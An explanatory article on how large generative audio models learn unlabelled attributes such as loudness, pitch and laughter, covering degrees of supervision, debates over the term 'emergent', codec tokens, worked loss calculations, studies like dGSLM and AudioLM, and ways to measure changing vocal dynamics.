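# Emergent capabilities in large generative audio models: how they learn attributes that were never labelled

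## What it means for a model to learn an attribute nobody labelled

A generative audio model is a neural network that produces speech, singing, music, sound effects, or a mixture of these. Some models read text aloud. Others continue a recording, and many accept both kinds of input, such as a sentence and a few seconds of the voice that should speak it. StepAudio 3 Gen, from the Chinese company StepFun, covers most of this range. According to the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), users write a request in three fields. One defines the speakers and their voices, another describes the scene, and the last lists the words and noises in order, with optional notes on how to deliver each line. The model then produces a single stretch of audio, which may contain two characters talking over background music.

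Many of these models work much like text chatbots. A separate network, the codec, cuts sound into short slices and replaces each slice with audio tokens, which are codes from a finite list. StepFun's codec makes 12.5 slices per second and describes each with 16 codes, each from a list of 2,048. The main network learns to predict the next codes from the earlier ones and any text in the request, and the codec turns its predictions back into sound. This procedure doesn't require anyone to label a voice as loud, tired or amused.

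"Large" refers to both the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the hours of audio in the training set. Until 2022, the leading text-to-speech systems learned almost exclusively from a few hundred hours of recordings, according to *BASE TTS* (Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues, 2024). That paper describes an Amazon system with about a billion parameters and 100,000 hours of training audio, which its developers then believed to be the largest of its kind. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger model, with 2 billion parameters and over 2 million hours in 30 languages. At Meta, *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) went up to 6.5 billion parameters and 6 million hours. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025) reports a model with 7 billion parameters and more than 100 million hours, or over 11,000 years of sound. As training sets grew to this size,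 it became impossible to annotate them by hand.

Much of the interest in these models concerns how they handle vocal dynamics, the changes in loudness, pitch, tempo and voice quality (whether the voice is breathy, creaky, tense and so on) within an utterance or sung phrase. For example, someone in a café who says, "Guess who's leaving the firm? Martin," might ask the question at normal volume, then slow down before the name and say it in a breathy whisper. A singer might start the last note of a ballad softly, let it swell, add vibrato and let it die away. A sentence whispered evenly throughout has little dynamic variation. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024), in *Expressivity and Speech Synthesis*, list almost the same parameters (pitch, voice quality, rhythm and pronunciation) as the carriers of emotion in speech. Engineers of early systems adjusted these parameters with hand-written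 rules, whereas current models adjust them implicitly, as a by-product of learning to produce speech in a given style.

An unlabelled attribute is a property of sound that varies in the training audio but isn't mentioned in any label, tag or caption given to the model. Whether an attribute is unlabelled depends on the training set, so loudness can be unlabelled for one company's model and labelled for another's.

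### Five degrees of supervision

The strongest form of supervision is an *explicit tag*. Developers give each recording a tag from a fixed list, such as "happy" or "whisper", and the network learns which sounds go with which tag. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller point out that the model covers only what is on the list, and that a list of categories suits attributes that fall into categories. Some commercial products still use tags. ElevenLabs, for example, controls emotion with text tags, according to CzechCrunch's *Směje se uprostřed věty a mluví jako člověk*.

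A *caption* describes the recording in free text, such as "an elderly man, out of breath, getting angrier". A model can write these captions. Xiaomi trained a separate model to describe the timbre, emotional style and background of its recordings, and *MiMo-Audio* lists both captioning and speech that follows written instructions among the training tasks. StepFun's training mix also included captioning, questions about tone of voice and accent identification, which the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* credits with exposing attributes such as timbre, emotion and accent. An attribute that no person labelled can therefore still be labelled in the training set.

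A transcript can also reveal a good deal about how a line probably sounded, for example when the line ends in an exclamation mark or "he whispered". Łajszczak and colleagues describe their 100,000 hours of audio as unlabelled, and they attached no emotion labels, but they did improve the transcripts. Their speech recogniser produced too little punctuation, so they searched the web for the original texts and restored about half of the material. Quotation marks rose by 300% and parentheses by 20,000%. This fixed audible glitches at rare punctuation marks. It presumably also gave the network many more clues about who is speaking and how, although they didn't measure that effect separately.

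Higuchi and colleagues trained their language model on *audio alone*, without any text. Whatever such a model learns must come from regularities in the sound. Their main tests concern vocabulary, grammar and the topic of story endings, not delivery. For a model to learn an attribute, the codec must preserve it. Łajszczak and colleagues designed their codes to drop the speaker's identity and the recording conditions, which a separate decoder restores. A network that predicts such codes has little chance to learn what they omit, however common it is in the recordings.

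The last degree is *absence*: the attribute occurs nowhere in the training data. Claims of absence need careful reading, because a task can be missing from the data while the attribute it involves is present. *MiMo-Audio* reports that the model generalises to tasks absent from its training data, including voice conversion, style transfer and speech editing. In the voice conversion test, the model received 16 pairs of clips, each with the same words spoken in voice A and voice B, followed by a new clip in voice A. It had to produce the new words in voice B. The training set may have contained no exercises in this format, but it certainly contained a vast number of different voices. A clean case of a missing attribute would be something like a model that sings although its training set contains no singing, but nobody can listen to 100 million hours of audio to confirm that there is none.

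Real systems mix these degrees, so they are harder to place than the scale suggests. Xiaomi and StepFun both started from language models already trained on large amounts of text, which includes many descriptions of people raising their voices. Łajszczak and colleagues started from random weights, so the only text their model learned from was its own transcripts. Labels can also affect a model through the selection of its training data. StepFun used machine-written descriptions to help select 1,500 hours of natural conversation for the final stage of training. Even if the model wasn't trained on those descriptions, they shaped the mix of voices it learned from.

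The request "speak up" shows how much depends on the training set. Suppose that five models all respond to it by getting louder.

| What the training set contains | Degree of supervision | What the louder answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clips tagged "loud" or "normal", plus software that turns the request into a tag | Explicit tag | The model reproduces a link that its developers taught it |
| Descriptions such as "she raises her voice over the traffic" | Caption | The model connects the wording of the request with the wording of the descriptions |
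| Novels read aloud, with the printed text ("Speak up!" followed by a line in capitals) | Transcript hint | Typography and verbs like "shouted" were enough |
| Phone calls without transcripts, in which one person asks the other to speak up and the other repeats the sentence louder | Audio alone | Learning how conversations continue was enough |
| Recordings that an engineer has levelled to one constant loudness throughout | Absence | The ability came from somewhere else, or the data are not what the developers thought |

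A listener could not tell these models apart without the training records, which companies often keep private. NDTV Profit's *Jack Dorsey's Block Unveils Dessa AI Model That Laughs* (2026) reports that Block, the payments company, says its voice model Dessa learned only from recorded speech. Block also says that Dessa raises its volume when asked to speak up, which the team says it did not explicitly teach. If that account of the data is right, Dessa may have learned this as a model could from phone calls, in which one person asks the other to speak up and a louder voice follows.

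### Three senses of "emergent ability"

Developers like to call such behaviour an emergent ability, a phrase with at least three meanings. It can mean that developers did not train the model for the ability, that larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, or that nobody could have predicted it from the performance of smaller models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used the second meaning as their definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and inferred the third from it.

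A model can meet one of these senses of "emergent" without meeting the others. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small network, only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board without being trained to. Finding this didn't require comparing model sizes, so "emergent" could apply only in the sense of "not trained for".

An ability can be absent from small models and present in large ones even when developers trained for it from the start. For example, if the developers of a family of speech models tag every whispered recording, the smallest model may still have too little capacity to produce a convincing whisper, while the largest can produce one. An ability that appears only at larger scales may also be predictable. Suppose the pitch range of the voices widens by the same amount with each doubling in model size, and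 listeners begin to call the result "expressive" at the fourth doubling. Expressive speech then appears only in the larger models, but anyone could have predicted where it would appear by extending the trend in pitch range.

An ability can also be unpredictable even if it was trained and is present in small models. For example, models of every size might produce some sarcasm from an explicit "sarcastic" tag, but with quality that jumps up and down from one size to the next, so no one can forecast how well the next model will do.

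Showing that nobody trained a model for an ability requires knowing its training data. Showing that the ability depends on scale requires several models that differ in size and preferably in nothing else. Unpredictability is the hardest to establish, because someone has to try seriously to forecast the ability and fail.

Speech researchers tend to mix different senses of "emergent". Łajszczak and colleagues quote the definition from Wei and colleagues, which compares small and large models. They then test difficult sentences (whispers, emotions, foreign words, long compound nouns) and stress that their model is not "explicitly trained to perform" these things, which is a different property. *Emilia* (2025), a paper that presents an open collection of 216,000 hours of speech, merges the two when it retells the finding, saying that with larger datasets, models render emotion from textual cues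 without explicit labels. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller define the emergent properties of large audio models as those that nobody explicitly trained for and that suitable prompting uncovers. They attribute these properties to scale, but concede that such a model still needs training on some styles before it can produce others. *MiMo-Audio* makes the strongest claim, since it combines tasks absent from the training data with a sudden jump in scores during training. However, that jump came as one model saw more data, which differs from comparing small models with large ones. In the title of *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of "complex prosodic, expressiveness, and linguistic challenges", "emergent" seems to mean little more than "difficult".

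### The complaint from complexity science

Researchers who study emergence in physics and biology find this usage too loose. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reviewed claims about text models and found the word applied to sharp improvements with scale, to internal "world models", and to any capability a model was not specifically trained for. They argue that most of this can be adequately described as learning, inference and compression, without a special term.

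Their own requirement is that a system acquire a new, shorter description that still predicts its behaviour. The standard example is a fluid, whose behaviour can be predicted from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without following every molecule. Sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient. A computer program that fails until someone writes its last loop also improves abruptly, and nobody calls that emergence. For a neural network, meeting the requirement means finding a small number of internal variables that summarise what the individual weights and activations are doing and that account for the ability, so good scores alone aren't enough.

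Part of this dispute is about vocabulary, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that emergence has no single accepted definition. A speech researcher could drop the word and still want to know how a model learned to whisper without a "whisper" label. More substantively, Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems whose simple parts produce order on their own, such as crystals, from systems that take in a lot of structure from outside, as language models clearly do. The more of the world the training data contain, the less surprising any ability becomes. This applies with some force to audio. A model that learns to predict 100 million hours of recordings is rewarded for predicting everything the codec preserves, including raised voices, so calling a behaviour "not explicitly trained for" means only that nobody wrote it down as a goal.

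Their standard is hard to meet. OthelloGPT is one of their better candidates, but they note that another study described its internal board as a large "bag of heuristics" and that there was only weak evidence that the network relies on the board to choose legal moves. Łajszczak and colleagues and Xiaomi both argue from the quality of the output, so neither claim would meet this standard. For "speak up", researchers would need to find a quantity inside the network that tracks vocal effort across speakers and sentences, and show that increasing it makes the voice louder.

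## How predicting audio teaches attributes that have no label

A computer receives a recording as a waveform, a list of numbers that give the air pressure at the microphone thousands of times a second. At 24,000 numbers a second and the usual 16 bits for each, one second of speech takes up 384,000 bits. A network could learn to predict these numbers one at a time, but a four-second sentence would take 96,000 steps, most of them for details much shorter than a syllable. Most of the systems in this section therefore compress the sound before predicting it.

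### From waveform to tokens and back

Several later models have adopted Mimi, the codec built for the voice assistant Moshi. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) describes Mimi's three parts. An encoder turns 24,000 audio samples per second into 12.5 vectors per second, each made of 512 numbers. Each vector covers a frame of 80 milliseconds, roughly the length of one speech sound. A quantiser replaces each vector with entries from finite lists, or codebooks. A decoder turns the chosen entries back into a waveform.

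A single codebook would have to be enormous to describe every possible frame well. *Residual vector quantisation* avoids this by using several codebooks in sequence, each coding the error left by the previous one. Suppose the encoder's output were a single number, 68.4. The first codebook contains 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, so the quantiser picks 75, which leaves an error of −6.6. The second contains −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, so it picks −5, which leaves −1.6. The third contains −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so it picks −2. The three choices add up to 68, which is within 0.4 of the original, and the codec stores only 15 entries for 125 possible combinations. Real codebooks contain vectors, but the procedure is the same.

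Mimi uses eight codebooks of 2,048 entries each. The first is trained to imitate WavLM, a network whose internal features are good for recognising speech. The other seven form a separate residual chain. Choosing one of 2,048 entries takes 11 bits, so at 12.5 frames a second Mimi uses 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits a second, about 1/350 of the original.

A codec can learn all this without labels. It is trained to compress a recording and rebuild it, with a penalty for the difference and often a second penalty based on a network trained to distinguish rebuilt sound from real sound. Codecs have grown along with the models that use them. *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) reports one with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 3 million hours of audio. Codec training can still use text, however. *MiMo-Audio* reports that Xiaomi's codec was also trained to help a language model transcribe speech, so transcripts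 partly shaped its tokens.

The eight codes in each frame must be put in order before the main network can predict the tokens, and designs do this differently. Moshi runs a 7-billion-parameter network once per frame, and a small second network fills in the codes within the frame (*Human-1 by Josh Talks*, 2026). In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) lay the codes end to end, which gives 100 tokens per second of sound, compared with about 4 for the same speech as text. To generate audio, the network draws a token at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

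### What the loss rewards

At each step the network gives a probability to every code that could come next. Training lowers the average loss

L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the network gave to that token after seeing all the earlier ones. With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is in bits. A token that the network considered 50% likely costs 1 bit. One at 90% costs 0.152 bits, and one at 10% costs 3.32.

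Loudness, mood and the speaker's identity don't appear in this formula. They matter because they change which tokens are likely to come next.

In a simple example, a training set contains unlabelled recordings, each equally likely to be loud or quiet. The codec gives each frame a loudness code, "high" or "low", which matches the recording's type 90% of the time. A network that doesn't use earlier frames can do no better than predict 50–50, for an average loss of 1 bit per frame. Given the recording's type, a network would assign 90% probability to the matching code, and its average loss would be 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits per frame. At 12.5 frames a second, the difference is about 6.6 bits a second.

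The network isn't given the type, but it can infer it from the first few frames. After one high code, the odds are 9 to 1 that the recording is loud. The chance of another high code is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the average loss on the second frame is 0.68 bits. On the third it is 0.59. Over a ten-second recording of 125 frames, the total loss is 125 bits for the network that ignores the past and 58.6 for the one that is given the type. For a network that infers the type as it goes, the total is at most 59.6, because inferring which of two equally likely types a recording belongs to adds at most 1 bit.

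To judge whether the audio is loud, the network only needs a running count of high codes minus low codes. Each high code multiplies the odds of "loud" by 9, and each low code divides them by 9. If training produces this count inside the network, the network can detect loudness even though no one gave it the word "loud" or any labelled examples.

The same reasoning applies to any hidden cause z, such as a speaker's age, a blocked nose or a tiled bathroom:

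p(next token | past) = Σ p(z | past) × p(next token | z, past)

where the sum runs over all possible values of z. The first factor is a guess about the cause, and the second is what the cause implies for the sound. A network with the lowest possible loss must produce the same probabilities as one that makes this guess explicitly.

A network may reach a low loss through a "bag of heuristics" like the one researchers described in OthelloGPT, so a low loss doesn't prove that the network contains a single "loudness" variable. The saving can also be small. Saving 6.6 bits a second is 0.6% of the 1,100 that Mimi's stream can carry. A small network may well use its limited capacity for regularities that save more, such as which sounds form words. An attribute also has to persist or recur to be worth inferring. If loudness changed at random with every frame, knowing its current value wouldn't help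 predict the next frame.

### When the voice changes partway through

If the speaker instead switches between loud and quiet during the recording, with a 2% chance at every frame, each stretch lasts four seconds on average. A network that ignores the past still has an average loss of 1 bit per frame, but the running count no longer works well. After four loud seconds with 45 high codes and 5 low ones, the high codes lead by 40. If the speaker then went quiet, it would take 40 low codes in a row, over three seconds, to bring the count back to even.

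The best predictor discounts old evidence. Let b be its belief that the voice is currently loud. Before each frame it allows for a switch:

b′ = 0.98 × b + 0.02 × (1 − b)

It then multiplies the odds by 9 if the new code is high and divides them by 9 if it is low. After a long run of high codes, b levels off at 99.7%. One low code lowers it to 83%, a second to 33% and a third to 5%. So the predictor treats one low code as probable noise, but two in a row, or 0.16 seconds of sound, as a probable change.

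A network that uses only the previous code has a loss of 0.71 bits per frame. One that tracks the state properly has a lower loss, but it can't get below 0.52 if the switches are random. In real speech, they often aren't random. If people on the phone tend to get louder after hearing "Sorry, you're breaking up", a network that has learned this connection can predict the switch before it happens. If it could predict every switch perfectly, its loss would return to 0.469. Minimizing the loss therefore favors networks that track how a voice changes and learn what makes it change.

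### How real codecs store loudness and pitch

Neural codecs have no separate code for loudness. Older codecs such as Opus store the loudness of each frame separately from the shape of the sound, so a vowel keeps much the same code when it gets louder. *The Equalizer* (Sadok, Girin and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) tested three neural codecs on 162 minutes of speech, changing only the volume. A shift of only 4 decibels altered between 55% and 85% of the codes, depending on the codec.

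The codes contain information about loudness, but it's spread over many of them, so a language model has to learn which codes stand for the same sound at different levels. Developers also train codecs on different ranges of volume. Sadok and colleagues note that training varied the level from −24 to +15 decibels for Mimi and from −10 to +6 decibels for the streaming version of EnCodec, an earlier codec.

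Pitch and timing are harder to judge. In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) used software to vary the pitch, length and pitch glide of the last syllable of "He arrived on time", producing 1,029 versions. A simple classifier then predicted each setting from the five versions with the most similar Mimi codes. It got the length right 92.3% of the time, the pitch 15.5% and the glide 8.1%.

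Length is easy because a longer syllable takes up more frames. Pitch accuracy was low but still above chance, even though the settings were only 10 hertz apart and near misses counted as errors. The classifier also treated the codes as arbitrary symbols, whereas a large network can learn that certain codes sound alike. The experiment used only one sentence, so it can't settle how much pitch information a language model could extract from Mimi's codes, but it suggests that pitch is harder to extract than length.

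### Tokens tuned to words

Predicting tokens can teach a model an attribute only if the tokens carry information about it. *Acoustic tokens* come from codecs designed to reconstruct the sound. *Semantic tokens* come from networks such as HuBERT, which learn to fill in hidden stretches of speech. Engineers group the network's internal activations into, for example, 500 clusters and use the cluster numbers as tokens. These tokens follow the speech sounds closely and drop much of the other information, which makes it easier for a language model to learn words.

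In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) measured how much prosody is lost in discrete speech tokens by changing the pitch or intensity of recordings and counting how many tokens changed. When they raised the intensity of a whole utterance, the tokens from HuBERT and two similar networks hardly changed, probably because these networks normalise the signal internally. More tokens changed when they raised the intensity of only one word.

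In the example above, a model trained on such tokens could not tell a loud recording from a quiet one, and learning the difference would not improve its predictions, however many hours of audio it trained on. It might still detect a change from loud to quiet within a recording, but the tokens reflect such changes only weakly. Raising the pitch of one word by 15% changed only about 6% of that word's tokens with 100 HuBERT clusters, and 13% with 2,000. The figures were 32% and 29% with emotion2vec, which was trained on emotional speech and rewarded for capturing the mood of the whole utterance.

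The following figures from *MiMo-Audio* show how much the choice of tokens matters. They compare English recordings with versions rebuilt from tokens. Speaker similarity measures how alike the voices are. PESQ predicts how good the speech sounds to listeners, on a scale that starts near 1, and STOI predicts how intelligible it is, with a maximum of 1.

| Tokeniser | Bits per second | Speaker similarity | PESQ (wideband) | STOI |
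|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 175 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 1,000 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Mimi | 1,100 | 0.74 | 2.07 | 0.89 |
| XCodec2.0 | 800 | 0.78 | 2.01 | 0.89 |
| BigCodec | 1,040 | 0.80 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| XY-Tokenizer | 1,000 | 0.82 | 2.14 | 0.90 |
| MiMo-Audio | 1,550 | 0.85 | 2.43 | 0.92 |

GLM-4-Voice takes its tokens from a speech recogniser, and almost nothing of the original voice survives. Xiaomi ran this comparison, and its own codec won with the highest bitrate in the table. GLM-4-Voice had by far the lowest, but an older comparison suggests that bitrate was not the reason for its result. *AudioLM*, a 2022 Google paper by Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, gave semantic tokens 6,000 bits a second instead of 250, and a score for the quality of the rebuilt sound rose only from 1.1 to 1.4. Acoustic tokens reached 3.3 with 2,000 bits a second. But they were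 much worse at telling similar syllables apart, such as "bit" and "bet", with errors in 22.4% of cases against 6.7% for the semantic tokens.

None of these scores measures mood or loudness directly. *TASLA* (2025) describes a better test for loudness, which correlates the loudness curves of the original and rebuilt recordings. For emotion, *AffectCodec* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.94 between original and rebuilt speech for its own codec, and 0.88 for another codec, FACodec. These figures depend on software that judges emotion, which is unreliable. In the same paper, recognition scores on six sets of unprocessed recordings ranged from 0.18 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect.

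A codec can also preserve an attribute without the language model learning it. The SALMon benchmark tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a recording with a consistent mood than to one whose mood changes abruptly, so guessing scores 50%. According to *LLM-Codec* (2026), a model built on BigCodec scored 48.5%, although BigCodec does well in the table above. The best model, built on the paper's own codec, scored 64%. The tokens must contain the information, but the language model must also learn to separate it from everything else they encode.

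Semantic and acoustic tokens are not as cleanly separated as their names suggest, and *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025), a survey with its own benchmark, argues that the distinction has notable limitations. Mimi's first codebook is supposed to be semantic, but when Ballier and colleagues replaced its codes for a sentence with arbitrary numbers, the sentence still sounded very similar.

### Diffusion and flow matching

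Some audio models don't predict tokens in sequence. A *diffusion* model learns to remove noise from a recording that has been mixed with it, and generates by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. *Flow matching* is a close relative. It mixes noise x₀ and a real recording x₁ into xₛ = (1 − s) × x₀ + s × x₁, where s runs from 0 to 1, and trains the network v to lower

‖v(xₛ, s, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

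where c stands for whatever else the network receives, such as text or a sample of the voice. In words, the network has to point from the noisy mixture towards the real recording. The answer with the lowest average error is the average direction over all the recordings that could lie behind this mixture. To find it, the network has to work out what kind of recording it's dealing with.

The loud/quiet example also applies here. Suppose frames in loud recordings have a level of 1.0, frames in quiet ones have a level of 0.2, and noise has drowned out one frame completely. A network that ignores the neighbouring frames does best by guessing 0.6, which gives a squared error of 0.16. A network that infers the type from the neighbours gets an error close to zero. The type is again unlabelled, but inferring it reduces the loss. The objectives differ, so the two kinds of loss aren't directly comparable.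 Many of these models also work on compressed sound, so they too can't learn what the compression removes.

A model can also predict continuous values in sequence. The company Standard Intelligence built hertz-dev, an 8.5-billion-parameter model of two-speaker conversation that predicts one vector of 32 continuous numbers every 125 milliseconds. The company tried starting from both a text model and random weights, and says that the model learned language either way. It argues that diffusion suits music and short clips, while live conversation requires prediction in sequence.

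### What 2,000 hours of telephone calls taught Meta's model

*Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov et al., 2022) provided the first strong evidence that prediction alone can teach conversational behaviour. It presented dGSLM, a model from Meta that learned from the Fisher collection of more than 16,000 English phone calls, about 2,000 hours in total, with each speaker on a separate channel.

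The team trained a HuBERT network on the calls themselves and sorted its output into 500 clusters, a large number that they chose so that the tokens would cover more than ordinary speech sounds. This gave 50 tokens a second per speaker. Two copies of the same six-layer Transformer then predicted the two channels. Connections in the top four layers let each copy see what the other speaker was doing. Since tokens of 20 milliseconds repeat a lot, the best version predicted only the points at which a token changed and how long the new one would last:

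L = −Σ log p(uₜ | both channels so far) + Σ |dₜ − d̂ₜ|

where both sums run over the changes in both channels, uₜ is the new token, dₜ is its real duration and d̂ₜ is the predicted one.

In the test, the model received 30 seconds of a real call and generated the next 90 seconds. The comparison system turned speech into text, continued the text and converted it to speech.

| Per minute of conversation | dGSLM | Text-based system | Real calls |
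|---|---|---|---|
| Laughs | 3.62 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Pauses within a speaker's turn | 5.4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Gaps between speakers | 7.2 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| Overlaps | 10.9 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Words | 212 | 217 | 181 |

The text-based system can't laugh because its transcripts contain no laughter. dGSLM clearly learned to laugh, but it is doubtful that it learned to laugh exactly as often as people do, despite its near-perfect match. Other versions of the same design laughed between 1.98 and 7.08 times a minute, so the rate depends heavily on the details of the training objective. In a later comparison in *Towards human-like spoken dialogue generation between AI agents from written dialogue* (2023), dGSLM laughed 998 times and real speakers laughed 1,268 times, so the model laughed about a fifth less often.

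The evidence on turn-taking is stronger, because one of the experiments isolates the cause. Adding the connections between the two copies of the model, with nothing else changed, cut the silent gaps between speakers from 10.7 seconds per minute to 3.6, close to the 4.4 seconds in real calls. dGSLM also reproduced the pattern that people pause for longer within their own turn than between turns. These pauses averaged 0.79 and 0.59 seconds in the real calls, and 0.67 and 0.40 seconds in the model's output.

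dGSLM's generated conversations made little sense. Listeners rated them 2.48 out of 5 for meaning, compared with 2.70 for the text-based system and 4.21 for real calls. They rated dGSLM higher for naturalness, at 3.70, compared with 2.38 for the text-based system and 4.23 for real calls. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low score for meaning to the short tokens and the small training set. The model apparently learned when people talk and laugh from 2,000 hours of audio, but would need far more to learn what they talk about.

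The paper's description of its training as "without any text or labels" is almost accurate. The dialogue model trained on the raw calls, but the team used transcripts to cut the calls into segments for training HuBERT and the network that produces the final sound. The latter network also received speaker labels. The dialogue model's tokens didn't explicitly encode intonation, so dGSLM is evidence that a model can learn laughter and timing without labels, but much weaker evidence that it can learn pitch this way.

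The yawns and the switches from neutral to angry or sleepy speech in Meta AI's *Generating chit-chat including laughs, yawns, 'ums,' & other nonverbal cues* (2022) came from a separate model that received the target emotion as a label. The announcement makes it easy to credit them to dGSLM by mistake.

### How AudioLM kept the speaker's voice

Later the same year, Google's AudioLM combined the two kinds of tokens. Borsos and colleagues trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts. It generates audio in three stages, each with its own Transformer of 0.3 billion parameters. The first predicts 25 semantic tokens per second, which represent the words and the rough structure of the sentence. The second predicts the four coarsest layers of acoustic codes, using the semantic tokens as a guide, and the third adds eight finer layers.

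AudioLM needed both semantic and acoustic tokens. A version trained on acoustic tokens alone kept the speaker and the sound of the room but tended to produce babble. When only semantic tokens guided the output, the words stayed the same but the speaker changed, and a classifier trained to recognise 291 speakers identified the original one in only 3.2% of the clips. When AudioLM also received the acoustic tokens of a three-second sample, the classifier identified the same speaker in 92.6% of the continuations. The model had no speaker labels, but it had to learn that a speaker stays the same from one second to the next in order to predict the acoustic tokens well.

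Ten listeners then judged 100 clips, half of them real and half with seven seconds of AudioLM's speech after a real opening. They were right 51.2% of the time, statistically no better than a coin toss. (A small neural network trained for the purpose was right 98.6% of the time, so the speech did contain traces that people missed.)

The evidence that AudioLM also preserves prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, is weaker. Borsos and colleagues listened to samples but didn't measure pitch or loudness in the continuations. Their ten listeners would probably also have noticed an abrupt change in manner of speaking. When Borsos and colleagues listened to several versions generated from the same semantic tokens, they found that rhythm and intonation hardly varied, so they concluded that the semantic tokens carry most of the prosody. This is compatible with the result from Onda and colleagues,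 because semantic tokens can keep the relative rise and fall of a sentence and still lose its overall level.

The method also worked for music. After training on 40,000 hours of piano recordings without sheet music, AudioLM continued four-second openings with a consistent melody. In 83.3% of comparisons, ten listeners preferred these continuations to those from a version that used only acoustic tokens, although the test included just 15 pairs.

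### Audio-only models since 2025

*NTPP* (2025) extended dGSLM's approach to a larger scale. It trained on about 140,000 hours of speech without text, then on the Fisher calls, and it predicts the two speakers' tokens in pairs. Llama-Mimi (2025) puts Mimi's semantic and acoustic codes into one sequence for a single network, where AudioLM needed three. The 2026 models are GSLM2, the much larger Meta model from Higuchi and colleagues, and an audio-only version of the models built by Manakul and colleagues. Block says its voice model Dessa also belongs in this group.

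Most developers have brought text back in, mainly because speech generated without it lacked meaning. *SLIDE* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write the conversation and a version of dGSLM to speak it. Moshi predicts text alongside the sound, so developers had to replace its text vocabulary to build a Hindi version. Mimi, its audio codec, handled Hindi without retraining.

Text may do little to help a model learn unlabelled attributes. Manakul and colleagues trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same computing budget and tested them on SALMon, which covers attributes such as consistency of voice, mood and background. The version trained only on semantic tokens scored 67.3%. Adding acoustic tokens raised the score to 70.1%, and adding transcripts as well raised it to 70.4%. However, adding acoustic tokens also reduced accuracy at telling real words from invented ones from 72.1%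 to 59.0%, and adding transcripts did not restore it.

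## Loudness, pitch and timing that change during an utterance

If one person says "I'm fine" in a flat voice and another's voice cracks on the second word, the two recordings may have nearly the same average loudness and pitch. They differ in how the voice changes within about a second. To study vocal dynamics, researchers therefore need curves showing loudness and pitch over time, as well as averages. They can then compare the curve a model produced with the one requested.

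### How to measure a moving voice

For the loudness curve, software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, typically starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and calculates the energy of each. If a frame contains N samples, x₁ to x_N, its level in decibels is

L = 10 × log₁₀((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / N)

Turning up the microphone adds the same number of decibels to every frame, so the loudness curve keeps its shape. Doubling every sample, for example, adds 6 decibels. The raw curve is jagged because a vowel can easily be 20 decibels stronger than the consonant next to it, so analysts smooth the curve over a few tenths of a second or compare only the peaks of the syllables.

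A recording's level can rise because the speaker raised their voice or because they moved closer to the microphone, which adds about 6 decibels for each halving of the distance in open air. But a raised voice also usually goes up in pitch, and its high frequencies gain more energy than its low ones.

The pitch contour tracks the fundamental frequency, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close. Software finds it by sliding a copy of the waveform along the original until the two match. At 24,000 samples a second, a voice at 200 hertz matches itself after 120 samples. It matches again after 240, so trackers sometimes report 100 hertz by mistake. People hear pitch changes as ratios, so researchers convert them to semitones with 12 × log₂(f₂ / f₁). A rise from 200 to 225 hertz is 2.04 semitones, and so is a rise from 100 to 112.5. The vocal folds don't vibrate during a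 whisper, so the contour has a gap there.

Analysts usually measure tempo in syllables per second and count pauses separately. In the café example, "Guess who's leaving the firm?" has six syllables and "Martin" has two. Suppose the question takes 1.2 seconds, the pause 0.6 and the name 0.7. The speaker slows from 5 syllables per second to 2.9. The average over the whole recording, including the pause, is 3.2, which matches neither part. Analysts also have to decide how long a silence must last to count as a pause, often about 0.2 seconds, because the "t" in "Martin" contains a short silence too.

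### A crescendo in numbers

Suppose a user asks three models for a four-second sung note that gets steadily louder, from −30 to −18 decibels, a fourfold increase in the sound wave's amplitude. An analyst measures the level of each note at the start and after each second.

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Correlation | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | −30 | −27 | −24 | −21 | −18 | | | |
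| Timid model | −26 | −25 | −24 | −23 | −22 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 2.4 dB |
| Quiet model | −36 | −33 | −30 | −27 | −24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 dB |
| Late model | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −18 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 3.6 dB |

The slope is the number of decibels that the model delivers for each decibel requested. With rₜ for the requested level at time t, yₜ for the produced one, and r̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

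slope = Σ (rₜ − r̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ (rₜ − r̄)²

The timid model has the lowest average error, although its crescendo covers only 4 decibels instead of 12. The quiet model has the highest, although its crescendo is exactly right and raising the volume would correct the remaining error. Correlation can't separate these two models, because it ignores the size of the rise. The late model has a fairly good slope of 0.80, but its loudness stays constant for three seconds and then jumps. Because any single score can hide a serious fault, a useful evaluation reports at least the correlation and the slope.

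### Producing an attribute and controlling it

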